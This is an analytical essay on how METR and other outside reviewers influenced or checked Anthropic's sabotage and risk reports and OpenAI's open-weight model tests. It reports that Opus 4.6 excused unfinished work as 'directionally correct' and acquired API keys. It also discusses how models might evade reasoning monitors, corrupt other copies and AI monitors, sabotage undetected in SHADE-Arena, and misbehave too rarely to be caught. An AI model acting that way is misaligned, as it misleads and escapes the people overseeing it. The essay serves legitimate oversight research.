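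METR's main disagreement with the report was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. This made METR slightly less confident that the risk was low. It still agreed with that conclusion, because its experience with previous models and Opus 4's limited abilities led it to consider such reasoning unlikely.

This is strong evidence, close to what Collier calls a smoking gun, that the review changed both the facts available to Anthropic and the argument it built on them. Anthropic's first answer shows its starting position, METR asked its question before the discovery, and the revision concerned the same narrow subject as the question. The account does not support the claim that METR changed the verdict.

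METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist, and it doesn't say which sections changed or quote the old and new wording, so readers are relying on METR's description of events. Anthropic read the review before publication and asked for no changes, which gives the account some support, but Anthropic was reading to catch confidential information, not to verify METR's history of the review.

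Anthropic might have discovered the pressure without METR. Its later system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 explains how it had addressed pressures of this kind in three of its models, so its own staff were working on the subject too. But Anthropic would have had little reason to call the pressure negligible in the checklist if it had already known about the problem. METR's question probably at least made the discovery happen sooner and got it into this report.

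In its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it does not train models in ways that directly encourage them to make their reasoning look a particular way. A footnote describes an indirect route for such encouragement. Early in its training, Opus 4.6 learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, and some of the oldest had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. METR had proposed in 2025 that Anthropic avoid unnecessary pressure on the chain of thought. Anthropic's later practice fits that proposal, but the company does not say whether METR's advice was the reason.

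METR also reports a smaller change to the pilot's public text. Anthropic had withheld details of how it ruled out dramatic differences in capability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR recommended that it summarise this material. In the final version, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", which expresses better algorithms as if they were additional computing power. It also added some details about how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR says that Anthropic made these additions in response to its recommendation. They helped readers understand what METR's agreement depended on, because these were the only redactions that METR considered material to its assessment. METR could not directly verify the estimates.

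### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 review

Outsiders can make a better comparison with the Opus 4.6 report, because METR published its objections from before and after Anthropic revised it. METR began its official review on 11 February 2026, a day after Anthropic published the report, so that review cannot have influenced the verdict in the first public version. METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points and sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic shared a revised report with METR on 3 March.

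METR assessed the original text in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and the revised text in a second review of the same title (2026). In the second review, METR removed two significant issues, six minor ones and one that it had already marked as resolved by private correspondence. The table compares the number of entries in each version with the figures for the pilot.

| Report under review | Type of entry | Earlier version of METR's review | Later version |
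|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 pilot | Significant issue | 6 | 3 |
| 2025 pilot | Minor issue | 17 | 9 |
| Opus 4.6 | Significant issue | 8 | 6 |
| Opus 4.6 | Minor issue | 15 | 9 |
| Opus 4.6 | Resolved by private correspondence | 3 | 2 |

The Opus 4.6 figures are easier to interpret because METR added no new issues in March and printed the full text of every issue it removed. A reader can therefore match each objection to the passage in Anthropic's February report that prompted it.

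One of the significant issues that were removed concerned where dangerous goals might come from. Anthropic had argued that its training was unlikely to produce a model with such goals. It mainly discussed reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for successful behaviour. Anthropic wrote that the most likely source of trouble in the near future was a model that learned to exploit flaws in the reward and then generalised from that habit. METR objected that misalignment could also arise in pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text, or in supervised fine-tuning, when it learns from examples of good answers.

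METR dropped this objection after reading the March version. It also raised its agreement with the claim from "mostly agree" to "agree", and its rating of the claim's analytical rigor from "significant issue(s)" to "sufficient". No other claim's ratings changed in its summary tables. In its February summary, METR had criticised an implicit assumption that sources of misalignment other than reinforcement learning could be ignored. It deleted that criticism in March. Anthropic evidently changed its treatment of those sources in a way that satisfied METR, but METR does not say whether the company added evidence, added an argument or made a weaker claim.

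One minor issue that METR no longer raised in March concerned how misalignment might spread between copies of the model. Anthropic had reasoned that if a large piece of information that caused misalignment reached hundreds of copies over a few days, some human operator would probably come across it. METR agreed for copies working inside Anthropic, but not for those used by customers. METR thought that Anthropic, by limiting its overall assessment to internal use, had assumed away the possibility that the problem would spread outside the company and then get in. Anthropic could have met the objection by arguing that outside spread was also manageable, which would strengthen the case for low risk, or by saying that its argument applied only inside the company, which would only make the limits of that case clearer.

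In some of its other objections, METR asked Anthropic to explain its claims. For example, Anthropic had written that poisoned training data would struggle to compete with ordinary training on any significant quantity of clean data. METR said that Anthropic had not spelled out its reasoning and that the statement was not obviously true. METR removed the issue in March, presumably because Anthropic had supplied the reasoning or changed the statement.

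METR was not always fully satisfied when it removed an issue. In February it asked Anthropic to state more clearly, and if possible in a testable form, which abilities a model would need for sabotage. In March it listed this as a removed significant issue, but its summary that month still criticises a relative lack of testable predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could perform. Anthropic may have improved the passage less than METR wanted, or METR may not have updated its summary.

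METR also withdrew a minor objection to Anthropic's statement that the model's known failures involved no apparent active attempt to hide anything from a monitor that could read its reasoning. METR had seen the model make excuses for unfinished work, for example by calling it "directionally correct", and still listed this as clearly misaligned behaviour after withdrawing the objection. The most natural explanation is that Anthropic qualified its statement, since revising the report could not have changed how the model behaved.

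The counts miss changes that settled only part of an issue. Anthropic had argued that a misaligned copy of Opus 4.6 could reach other copies only through monitored "plain-text" channels. In February METR objected that text can seem harmless to people and still cause misalignment, and that a message able to corrupt other copies might corrupt the AI monitors too. Only the second objection remains in the March review, but the entry counts as one minor issue in both.

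### What the revision left alone

All six significant issues that remained in March concerned the evidence or premises behind the verdict. Four were about whether Anthropic's alignment assessment, its set of tests for misaligned goals and behaviour, would have caught a model that was hiding something. METR expected that models could recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial. Another issue was that Opus 4.6's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down had not been directly measured after a serious effort to draw it out.

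Anthropic would have needed new experiments to answer most of these objections. It shared its revision less than three weeks after the official review began and six days after receiving the draft review, which was enough time to clarify an argument but probably too little to build and run demanding tests. Most of the objections that METR removed were ones Anthropic could answer by rewriting a passage. This helps explain why the review had a visible effect on the argument but much less effect on the evidence.

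The sixth objection is an exception because Anthropic could seemingly have met it by adding a sentence. METR wanted the company to state that its assessment would no longer hold if another major AI developer, which might have weaker safeguards, used a Claude model at scale. Anthropic had included a premise of this kind in the 2025 pilot. It may have left the premise out in 2026 because, as it says in the same report, it expects some other frontier developers to use Opus 4.6 to a substantial degree. That would be hard to reconcile with a premise that none of them does so at scale.

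Anthropic's verdict did not change, and METR still agreed in March that the risk was "very low but not negligible". METR raised no critical issue in February or March, so by its own definitions none of its objections was likely to affect the key conclusion. The unchanged verdict is therefore not evidence that Anthropic resisted pressure to change it. In *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, an outside commentator also found the pilot's low-risk conclusion unsurprising. A good review will usually leave a sound verdict in place, so we can't tell from these two cases what Anthropic would have done if METR had rejected a verdict.

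METR also said that it would have been less confident in its agreement with the report if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability. This evidence came from outside the report and supported METR's verdict regardless of whether Anthropic had revised the text.

### Objections settled in private

METR sometimes changed its assessment because of information that Anthropic shared privately and did not add to the report. METR labels these cases, so readers can distinguish them from issues it dropped after reading the revised text.

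| Subject of METR's objection | What Anthropic supplied | What METR did |
|---|---|---|
| Why Opus 4.6 had improved on refusals to help with AI safety research | A private explanation of the cause | Withdrew a minor issue |
| Whether the model writes out its reasoning when it decides to cheat on impossible tasks | A private statement that it generally does | Withdrew a minor issue |
| Whether training environments reward the pursuit of power | Private scan results and an account of human checks | Reduced a significant issue to a minor one |
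| The missing result of a test called Subversion Strategy | Private confirmation that the model did poorly, then new information in the March report | Withdrew a minor issue, then deleted the entry |

In the first two cases, METR changed its position but Anthropic didn't change its published argument. METR may have been right to do so, because a private explanation can be convincing. But someone who reads only Anthropic's report still sees the text that METR originally found inadequate. Counting these issues as corrections would overstate how much METR changed the report.

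The third case shows how a reviewer can make some private information public. Anthropic had asked an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, to score each of its reinforcement learning environments from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to encourage power-seeking or attempts to influence the wider world. No environment scored above 18, though Anthropic reported that it had excluded a small minority in which the scoring failed to run. METR disclosed in its own review that the scoring had failed in 4% of environments, and that Anthropic had done a basic human review to check that those did not look more worrying than the rest. Readers can therefore see roughly why METR became less concerned, although they can't examine the results themselves.

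Only the Subversion Strategy case moved from private correspondence into the report. The test checks whether a model could misbehave too rarely for testers to see but often enough to do so at least once across the many uses of a released model. Anthropic had written that it had no confidence in the results because it had not drawn out the model's full ability on the task. METR thought Anthropic should publish the result anyway. After Anthropic privately confirmed that performance was low, METR withdrew the issue but kept a note of it. METR deleted the note after Anthropic added information to the March version. Anthropic's private information changed METR's view, and Anthropic later changed the report after a specific request from METR.

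Private information sometimes added to METR's concerns. Anthropic had published that Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without a monitor noticing, when the monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true figure was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to deceive a monitor, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. The issue was on METR's list in both versions. Anthropic also gave METR more details about the model's tendency to acquire API keys, the credentials that let software use a service, and METR counted this among its examples of clearly misaligned behaviour.

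### The revised report and the public version

When METR (2026) released the two reviews, it wrote that it expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the March version in content, though not necessarily in wording. It promised a new review if the update contained anything else that materially affected its opinions. It recommended that, until the update, readers use its February review, which covers the report as METR first received it.

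No revised public version had turned up by October 2026, though Anthropic may have released one. Anthropic's log of updates related to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) records the publication of the Opus 4.6 report on 10 February but has no entry for a revision as of its last update on 26 May. The log deals mainly with the policy itself, so Anthropic could have replaced the report without mentioning it there. Anthropic had also begun to publish risk reports covering all its deployed models, and it may have put the improved arguments in one of those and left the older report unchanged.

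The public version from February corresponds to the text that METR first criticised. It contains the passages on reinforcement learning and spreading misalignment that METR quoted, and it gives no result for Subversion Strategy. Its table of contents lists no changelog. Anthropic did keep a changelog for the same model's system card, and it included changes as small as correcting a test score from 70.7% to 70.6%.

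Readers can therefore check only part of METR's account of the revision. They can read Anthropic's original passage and METR's objection, and see that METR withdrew the objection after receiving a new draft, but they cannot read the new passage. METR's statement is good evidence that Anthropic changed something. Without the March text, though, readers cannot judge whether the company strengthened its reasoning or merely claimed less. As long as the revision stays private, they also have no better argument from Anthropic than they had before METR's review, even if the company's staff do.

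### The internal review as a rival explanation

Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team also reviewed both reports. For the pilot, Anthropic requested reviews from this team and METR to try out a possible accountability process, and published both alongside the report. When reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, the team could read the unredacted text, so it could have raised many of the same objections as METR.

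A reader who compared the drafts and knew only about METR's review might credit METR with revisions that Anthropic's internal team had prompted, or would have prompted anyway. METR says that Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report in response to METR's correspondence and initial review, and that Anthropic addressed many of the points in METR's first review of the pilot. But METR would receive the credit for these changes, and it wasn't necessarily able to know what Anthropic's own staff had asked for.

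The two reviews were not fully independent. In both cases Anthropic gave METR a draft of the internal team's review, and in the pilot it did so shortly after work began. METR could have learned of a problem from that draft and included it among its objections. During the pilot METR also had permission to speak with Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, about Apollo's observations of an early version of Opus 4. METR may have strengthened points from these sources or made Anthropic take them more seriously, but their appearance in its review does not show that METR raised them first.

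New evidence about the models is less likely to explain the pilot's revisions. Anthropic set the report's evidence cutoff at 20 August, the day the official review began, so later incidents should explain few of the changes. The cutoff cannot have been absolute, because Anthropic looked into the training pressure on the chain of thought after METR started asking questions.

The internal team's feedback is less likely to explain some revisions than others. METR ties the chain-of-thought finding to its own request for details, and the new information about Subversion Strategy to an exchange with Anthropic about that test. The internal team may have asked about the same things, but METR gives a specific sequence of events in each case. It gives no comparable detail for most of the decline from 23 issues to 12 in the pilot. METR published only the totals for its earlier version of that review,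 so readers cannot check which of the 23 issues the internal team had also raised.

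## Reviews that accept the conclusion but not the evidence for it

A reviewer can agree that a risk is very low and still think the developer has failed to show it. For example, in its May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. Someone who heard only that METR agreed might think it had endorsed Anthropic's argument.

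The review covers one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. It is separate from the review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report that METR published in March, though METR reused some private material from that work.

### A verdict that rested on a staff survey

The section concerns models that could carry out research and development (R&D) in place of people. Anthropic concentrated on AI research, the field it understands best, and treated automation there as an early sign of automation elsewhere. In outline, it argued:

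1. Claude Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate research in key fields, and is not very close to being able to.
2. This is enough to consider the risk low for the time being.
3. Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models are therefore very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, whatever the field.

Most of Anthropic's tests could no longer support the first step, because its models scored too close to the maximum for the results to be informative. Anthropic instead relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work through a task in steps).

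Anthropic's report gave the result as "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." The model's system card added that five respondents had at first chosen an answer other than "under 50%". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic counted the missing answer as a "no" and told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question. The correct count is fifteen people who put the chance below 50%, eleven from the start and four after the follow-up, and one who never directly answered.

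### What METR objected to

METR's most basic complaint was that the survey did not let respondents express strong confidence. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 0.5%.

A simplified formula shows why this matters:

P(catastrophe) = P(model can automate research) × P(catastrophe if it can).

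Suppose, for illustration, that the last probability is 2%. If the chance that the model can automate research is 45%, the risk is 0.45 × 0.02 = 0.009, or about 1 in 110. If the chance is 0.5%, the risk is 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The survey could not distinguish between these two cases, although only the second looks much like a "very low" risk of catastrophe.

The section focused on what the model could do, though Anthropic could have tried to show that a catastrophe would be unlikely even if the model could automate research. Anthropic acknowledged, and METR agreed, that its risk reports would have to become more comprehensive if it was no longer confident that Opus 4.6 lacked this ability. The short argument was therefore meant for a model that clearly could not automate research, and fifteen answers of "under 50%" do not show that Opus 4.6 is such a model.

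METR also thought the survey's wording might have encouraged reassuring answers. The title mentioned ASL-4, a stricter safety level in Anthropic's policy, and staff read in the opening line that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. METR thought this could make them somewhat more likely to rule it out, though it did not consider it inappropriate to tell people what a survey was for. The key question was in a table whose label referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which METR thought could anchor staff to a low estimate of the model's capabilities.

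Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. Selective follow-up can bias a result even without pressure, because it can correct people who misread the question and answered too high, but not those who misread it and answered too low.

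METR doubted that staff could estimate such things well in any case. Its randomized trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's judgements about AI's effect on their own work. It was especially sceptical when people who had spent little time with a model estimated how much it could improve with better tools. METR did not claim that the staff had underrated Opus 4.6. People who estimate badly may err in either direction, so this objection weakens the survey as evidence of safety but does not make it evidence of danger.

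Two further objections would have applied even to a perfect survey. METR thought Anthropic was probably right to treat AI research as an early sign of automation in other sciences, but said this needed an explicit argument. Anthropic might, for example, have compared models with human experts in several fields. METR had not investigated the question deeply because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons.

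METR also argued that AI could greatly accelerate progress before it automated research completely. Models might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. This could speed up AI progress enough to cause the dangers that Anthropic was worried about. The objection challenges the second step of the argument, that the model's inability to fully automate research is enough to consider the risk low. METR marked itself "uncertain" about that step, even though it agreed with the statements before and after it.

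### Why METR agreed anyway

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based only on the evidence in the published report. Anthropic also gave METR private information, including an analysis of how staff used its models, results from an index of model capabilities and examples of mistakes by Opus 4.6. METR considered this meaningful evidence that the risk was lower, but not enough to call it very low.

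Evidence from outside the report provided the remaining support for the conclusion. METR had tested several Claude models, including Opus 4.6, to estimate the length of the software tasks they could complete, and it had early results from another test, MirrorCode. Opus 4.6 had also been in public use for months, with no credible reports that it had substantially automated any scientific field relevant to the risk.

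METR's agreement drew on months of public use that came after Anthropic published its conclusion in February, so it supports the conclusion but not the method Anthropic used to reach it. If Anthropic used the same survey to clear a much more capable model for release, it would have to decide before seeing what happened in public use. The public record is also an imperfect guide to what a model does inside Anthropic, where rapid automation of AI research might go unreported. METR had seen some results of the company's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, which partly fills that gap.

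Anthropic's conclusion may have been well founded when the company reached it, because its staff had worked with the model and it had evidence that it did not publish. But METR saw some of that unpublished evidence and still needed more, and readers who had only the report had even less evidence.

METR's grades can also mislead, because they reflect how far an objection threatens the conclusion given everything METR knows. An argument can therefore fail on its own evidence without METR grading any issue as critical. In this review, METR reported no critical issues, but it said that without outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have graded some issues as critical if the answers had been insufficient.

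### The edits METR expected

METR began its official review on 6 March 2026, after Anthropic had published the report, so the review could not have influenced the original verdict. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April it shared two versions of the review. The original assessed the report as it stood, while the updated version accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make in response. METR removed one significant and one minor issue from the updated version.

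| METR's objection | Grade | Main basis for it | In the updated review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant | Private correspondence | Removed |
| The report omitted the word "modest" when describing the improvements to scaffolding | Minor | Survey questions sent privately | Removed |
| The lowest answer was "under 50%" | Significant | Survey questions sent privately | Kept |
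| Staff may judge AI's abilities poorly | Significant | METR's earlier trials | Kept |
| AI research needs a justification as an early sign for other fields | Significant | Published report | Kept |
| Large acceleration could come before full automation | Significant | Published report | Kept |
| Anthropic followed up selectively | Minor | System card and private summaries | Kept |
| The survey's framing favoured reassuring answers | Minor | Survey questions sent privately | Kept |
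| Only 16 people responded | Minor | Published report | Kept |

Both expected edits would correct Anthropic's description of the survey without improving the survey itself or adding evidence about the model. METR's overall judgement was the same in both versions. Since METR identified a specific error and expected a matching edit, this is fairly strong evidence that the review led Anthropic to accept a correction to the count, but it is no evidence that METR changed the verdict.

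METR removed the issues from its review before Anthropic had revised anything. In the original review, METR reported a significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence. In the updated one, it reported none, with a footnote saying that this assumed Anthropic would correct the count. METR advised readers to use the original and promised a further review if the revised report contained other changes that materially affected its opinions. Neither organisation appears to have confirmed publicly that Anthropic made the two edits, so they count only as expected changes.

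It is also unclear whether Anthropic improved its later surveys. METR had recommended offering an answer such as "under 1%" or letting people enter any percentage. It also recommended more respondents, neutral wording and a description of how long each person had used the model. The later staff surveys that have become public were about productivity, so they do not show whether Anthropic changed how it asks if a model could replace a researcher. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November study of research speed drew on informal polls in which employees estimated how much more productive AI made them.

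Anthropic's later reasoning moved closer to METR's advice in some respects. METR had recommended indicators that might give earlier warning of rapid progress, such as changes in algorithmic efficiency. By September, Anthropic supported its conclusion about Mythos 5.1 partly with its capability index and internal measures of acceleration. But Anthropic had already described monitoring for acceleration in the February report, before METR's review began, so the idea didn't come from that review.

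Anthropic also listed an updated threshold for automated AI research in its August report. A doubled pace of progress is enough to cross it, which fits METR's objection about acceleration. This is only weak evidence that METR influenced the change, because Anthropic's own staff were also tracking acceleration and could have seen the need for such a rule themselves.

### The October review and SecureBio's pilot

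In October 2026 the newsletter thezvi used the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". The heading would describe the May review well, but its date suggests it refers to a newer one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed a different section of a later report. METR published three easily confused reviews of risk report sections in 2026.

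| Published | Section reviewed | Anthropic report | What METR worked from |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Automated R&D | February 2026 | The report, private supplements and answers to questions, and METR's own evidence |
| October | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | August 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report only |
| November | Automated R&D | August 2026 | A private version of the report and extensive non-public data |

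METR's agreement in October had a different basis from its agreement in May. Jurkovic and colleagues called their October review relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal report. They could judge whether Anthropic's reasoning followed from the facts it gave, but they did not independently check those facts. METR's agreement in May depended on what it found outside the report. The newsletter's heading could describe either review, though the May review supports the conclusion better and contains harsher criticism of the report.

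The October review could not have caused the higher misalignment rating, which Anthropic had already published in the August report. METR made small changes to the review after receiving Anthropic's comments, mostly to wording and clarity, but it said that none of its conclusions changed during the publication review.

SecureBio worked on a different part of the risk reports. Anthropic's February report had two chapters on chemical and biological weapons, one of them about novel weapons. METR reviewed neither, although the conclusion it accepted covered automated research in any field. It noted that those chapters might contain evidence that the risk from automation in their fields was very low. Reuters reported in mid-October that SecureBio had published a pilot review of the February report and was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August one. The pilot is therefore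 not an outside opinion on Anthropic's August conclusions, and METR's opinion on automated research can't substitute for one.

A review that relies on a developer's account can miss problems the developer has not noticed, as a later discovery about the weapons safeguards shows. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published the day after the report of the same name, describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests. When Anthropic disclosed the gap, which it had not noticed earlier, it retroactively gave a less reassuring rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

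An eleven-month gap disclosed in August 2026 must have begun by September 2025, well before the February report. A reviewer who relied on Anthropic's description of its safeguards could have found the reasoning sound without learning that the filters had failed. To find the gap, the reviewer would have needed to test the filters or examine their performance records.

### Agreement from public evidence alone

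Outsiders can also review a developer's conclusion without being invited. In September 2026, one such group examined Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not cross the CB-2 threshold. A model crosses that threshold if it can replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon. The group used only what Anthropic had published and agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed the threshold.

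The group nevertheless thought that Anthropic relied too heavily on the judgement of a few experts. Most of the company's case depended on the model's failure to provide good strategic judgement, original ideas and reliable technical guidance when people tested it. The reviewers estimated that fewer than ten experts might have taken part, and that only three had given feedback on how much the model could help with chemical weapons. As with the staff survey, the verdict may have been correct but depended on the opinions of a few people.

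The reviewers also suspected that one automated test had understated the model's ability. In a task on modelling and designing RNA sequences, people were told to spend no more than two to three hours. The model had a graphics processor, up to two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the small pieces of text in which its use is measured). The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour. A person's time on the task would then cost between $300 (two hours at $150) and $750 (three hours at $250), or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens.

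The reviewers themselves estimated that people received 2 to 10 times more resources than the model, perhaps because they also counted the cost of the processor. The published result did not establish whether a larger budget would have raised the model's score, so the reviewers asked Anthropic to show how the score changed as the model received more computing power.

This kind of agreement is useful mainly as a check on the published argument. The Mythos 5.1 reviewers could see that the sample was small and could question the budget, just as METR could criticise parts of the automated research argument from the public report. But METR learned of the missing survey answer only through private correspondence. Before that, a careful outsider would have had to accept Anthropic's statement that no participant believed the model met the threshold. The Mythos 5.1 reviewers likewise had to accept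 Anthropic's account of what its experts had found, so their agreement means that the conclusion seems reasonable if that account is accurate and complete.

These reviewers had one advantage over invited reviewers, because Anthropic had given them no access that it could withdraw if they disagreed. Their review came after Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 with its verdict, so it could influence only later decisions. They objected that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it had given outside testers a near-final version to examine other dangers. Pointing to SecureBio's earlier review, they proposed that an outside assessor should see all the private data behind the verdict, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion about the risk.

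## Recommendations adopted and declined

In the Anthropic cases, most of what the public knows about the company's response to its reviewers comes from METR. OpenAI published its own account of how it responded to the 2025 review of its tests on gpt-oss-120b. An appendix to the model card lists recommendations that OpenAI adopted and some that it declined. METR, one of the reviewers, also published an account, so readers can compare the two.

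OpenAI had retrained copies of the model to see whether an attacker could bring it up to the High threshold in biology or hacking. The question mattered because OpenAI could not withdraw the model once people had downloaded it.

METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang reviewed the method using a draft of the research paper, which had preliminary results from a different OpenAI model, o4-mini. They could also question the researchers in a one-hour session. According to METR, its recommendations went to the researchers and the Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b in light of the reviewers' advice. The review therefore came early enough to affect both the tests and the verdict, though timing alone does not show that it did.

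### Reconciling the counts

METR made 17 recommendations and marked 6 as high-urgency. It later read the published paper and judged how many of them OpenAI had implemented. METR gives the figures for high-urgency recommendations and for all recommendations in each category, and the other figures in the table follow from these by arithmetic. "Elicitation" means drawing out a model's full ability.

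| Type of recommendation | High-urgency | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional evaluations | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | None made | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 (83%) | 3 of 11 (27%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |

METR counted every high-urgency recommendation as implemented except a request for clear criteria for the High threshold, which it considered partly addressed.

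METR also writes that OpenAI indicated in the model card that it had incorporated 9 of the 17 recommendations. OpenAI probably counted the request for criteria as adopted, which would raise the total from 8 to 9. However, neither the card nor the version that OpenAI published at launch gives a separate figure for METR. METR may have got the figure by matching its recommendations to the card's list, or from OpenAI directly.

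The card's totals cover all three reviewers. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as high-urgency, so it acted on 2 of the other 10. In both accounts, OpenAI adopted most of the urgent recommendations and few of the rest.

Readers can't work out how OpenAI treated SecureBio and Kang by subtracting METR's figures from the card's. The card gives 22 recommendations, 12 of them urgent, while METR's figures are 17 and 6. Subtracting leaves SecureBio and Kang with 5 recommendations, 6 of them urgent, which is impossible. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations, in which case one that METR considered routine could count as urgent because another reviewer had marked it so.

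### What OpenAI declined

OpenAI did not act on 11 of the 22 recommendations, and it published reasons for only three, all of them high-urgency.

- A reviewer wanted OpenAI to apply "best-of-N" scaffolding, in which a model produces several options and the best one is chosen, to all its evaluations. OpenAI replied that it had partly done such experiments elsewhere and expected little gain from repeating everything.
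- A reviewer wanted it to drop a biology test called ProtocolQA from its thresholds, because the test covers real-world troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test gave a unique safety signal, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.
- A reviewer wanted a comparison that took account of refusals by closed models, to show how far an open model could fill the gaps they leave for an attacker. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks in its tests, so the comparison would reveal little about truly malicious ones.

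Published reasons are useful because readers can check some of them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's paper on the tests, reports that a best-of-N method and two other techniques each raised the model's hacking scores by at most four percentage points. On hacking, this supports OpenAI's answer to the scaffolding request, but the support is weaker for biology, where the researchers tried a different way of combining answers.

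OpenAI wrote in its November 2025 blog post, *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, that it had given rationales for the items it did not adopt, and METR confirms that it received such rationales. But the public card includes neither the request nor the reason for 8 of the 11 declined recommendations, so readers can't tell whether those eight were trivial.

### The corrected ProtocolQA test

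ProtocolQA tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's version has 108 questions. In each, the model reads about a procedure with a serious error and the failed result, and has to explain how to fix the procedure. METR concentrated on this test because o3, an earlier OpenAI model close to the High threshold, had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on ProtocolQA. A model's result on this test therefore seemed especially important to its classification.

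METR recommended additional robustness checks. It reports that an earlier version of ProtocolQA overestimated performance, and that OpenAI fixed the problems and reran all the models. METR does not say what inflated the scores. OpenAI reran o3 with a list of blocked websites, so one possible cause is that models with web access could look up answers.

This correction, which a reviewer advised, lowered the models' scores. That made the models look less dangerous and a verdict of "below High" easier to defend, although readers might expect an outside review to push a developer toward a more cautious conclusion. The correction was still an improvement, because an inflated score is a poor guide to what a model can do.

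Neither organization published the scores from before the correction, so the correction's effect on the verdict is uncertain. It could have moved the retrained gpt-oss-120b from above OpenAI's expert baseline of 54% on this test to below it, or the model could have been below the baseline on both versions. The second case is more likely, because o3 had apparently fallen short even before the correction and the retrained gpt-oss-120b did worse than o3 on ProtocolQA.

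Another of METR's recommendations could have had the opposite effect. METR asked OpenAI to train the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA, which could raise its score. OpenAI used o3 to insert errors into procedures from the internet, then trained gpt-oss-120b to spot them. The model still did not reach the expert baseline. This supports the verdict better than the correction does, because the model failed even though OpenAI had tried to make it pass.

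### The scaling plots

METR also asked for plots showing how scores in biology and hacking rise when a model gets more computing power or more attempts. A low score is less reassuring if an attacker can let the model try a hundred times.

METR and OpenAI disagree about how fully OpenAI met this request. METR counted it as implemented but said that OpenAI had provided the plots for only one evaluation, a biology test of tacit knowledge (practical know-how that scientists rarely write down). OpenAI wrote in its system card that it had added plots for both biology and hacking. The published card also contains two plots for hacking challenges, which supports OpenAI's account. METR may have been thinking only of biology, or may have overlooked the hacking plots.

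For the biology plot, the researchers had several copies of the model answer each question independently and took the most common answer. Adding copies did not improve the score. For hacking, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of professional-level challenges at least once. Wallace and colleagues thought a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts in private, for example when searching open-source code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

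The plots gave readers new information about risk, but OpenAI did not publish one for ProtocolQA, where it would have been most useful because METR thought the classification might depend on that test. On the tacit knowledge test, the model already outscored the 80th percentile of human experts.

### The request for criteria

METR asked OpenAI to state clearly what would qualify a model as High and to justify those criteria, including its use of ProtocolQA. This request is more directly relevant to the verdict than METR's others because the biology results were mixed. The table compares the retrained gpt-oss-120b with the human baselines OpenAI reported.

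| Biology test | Human baseline | Retrained gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% (experts) | Above |
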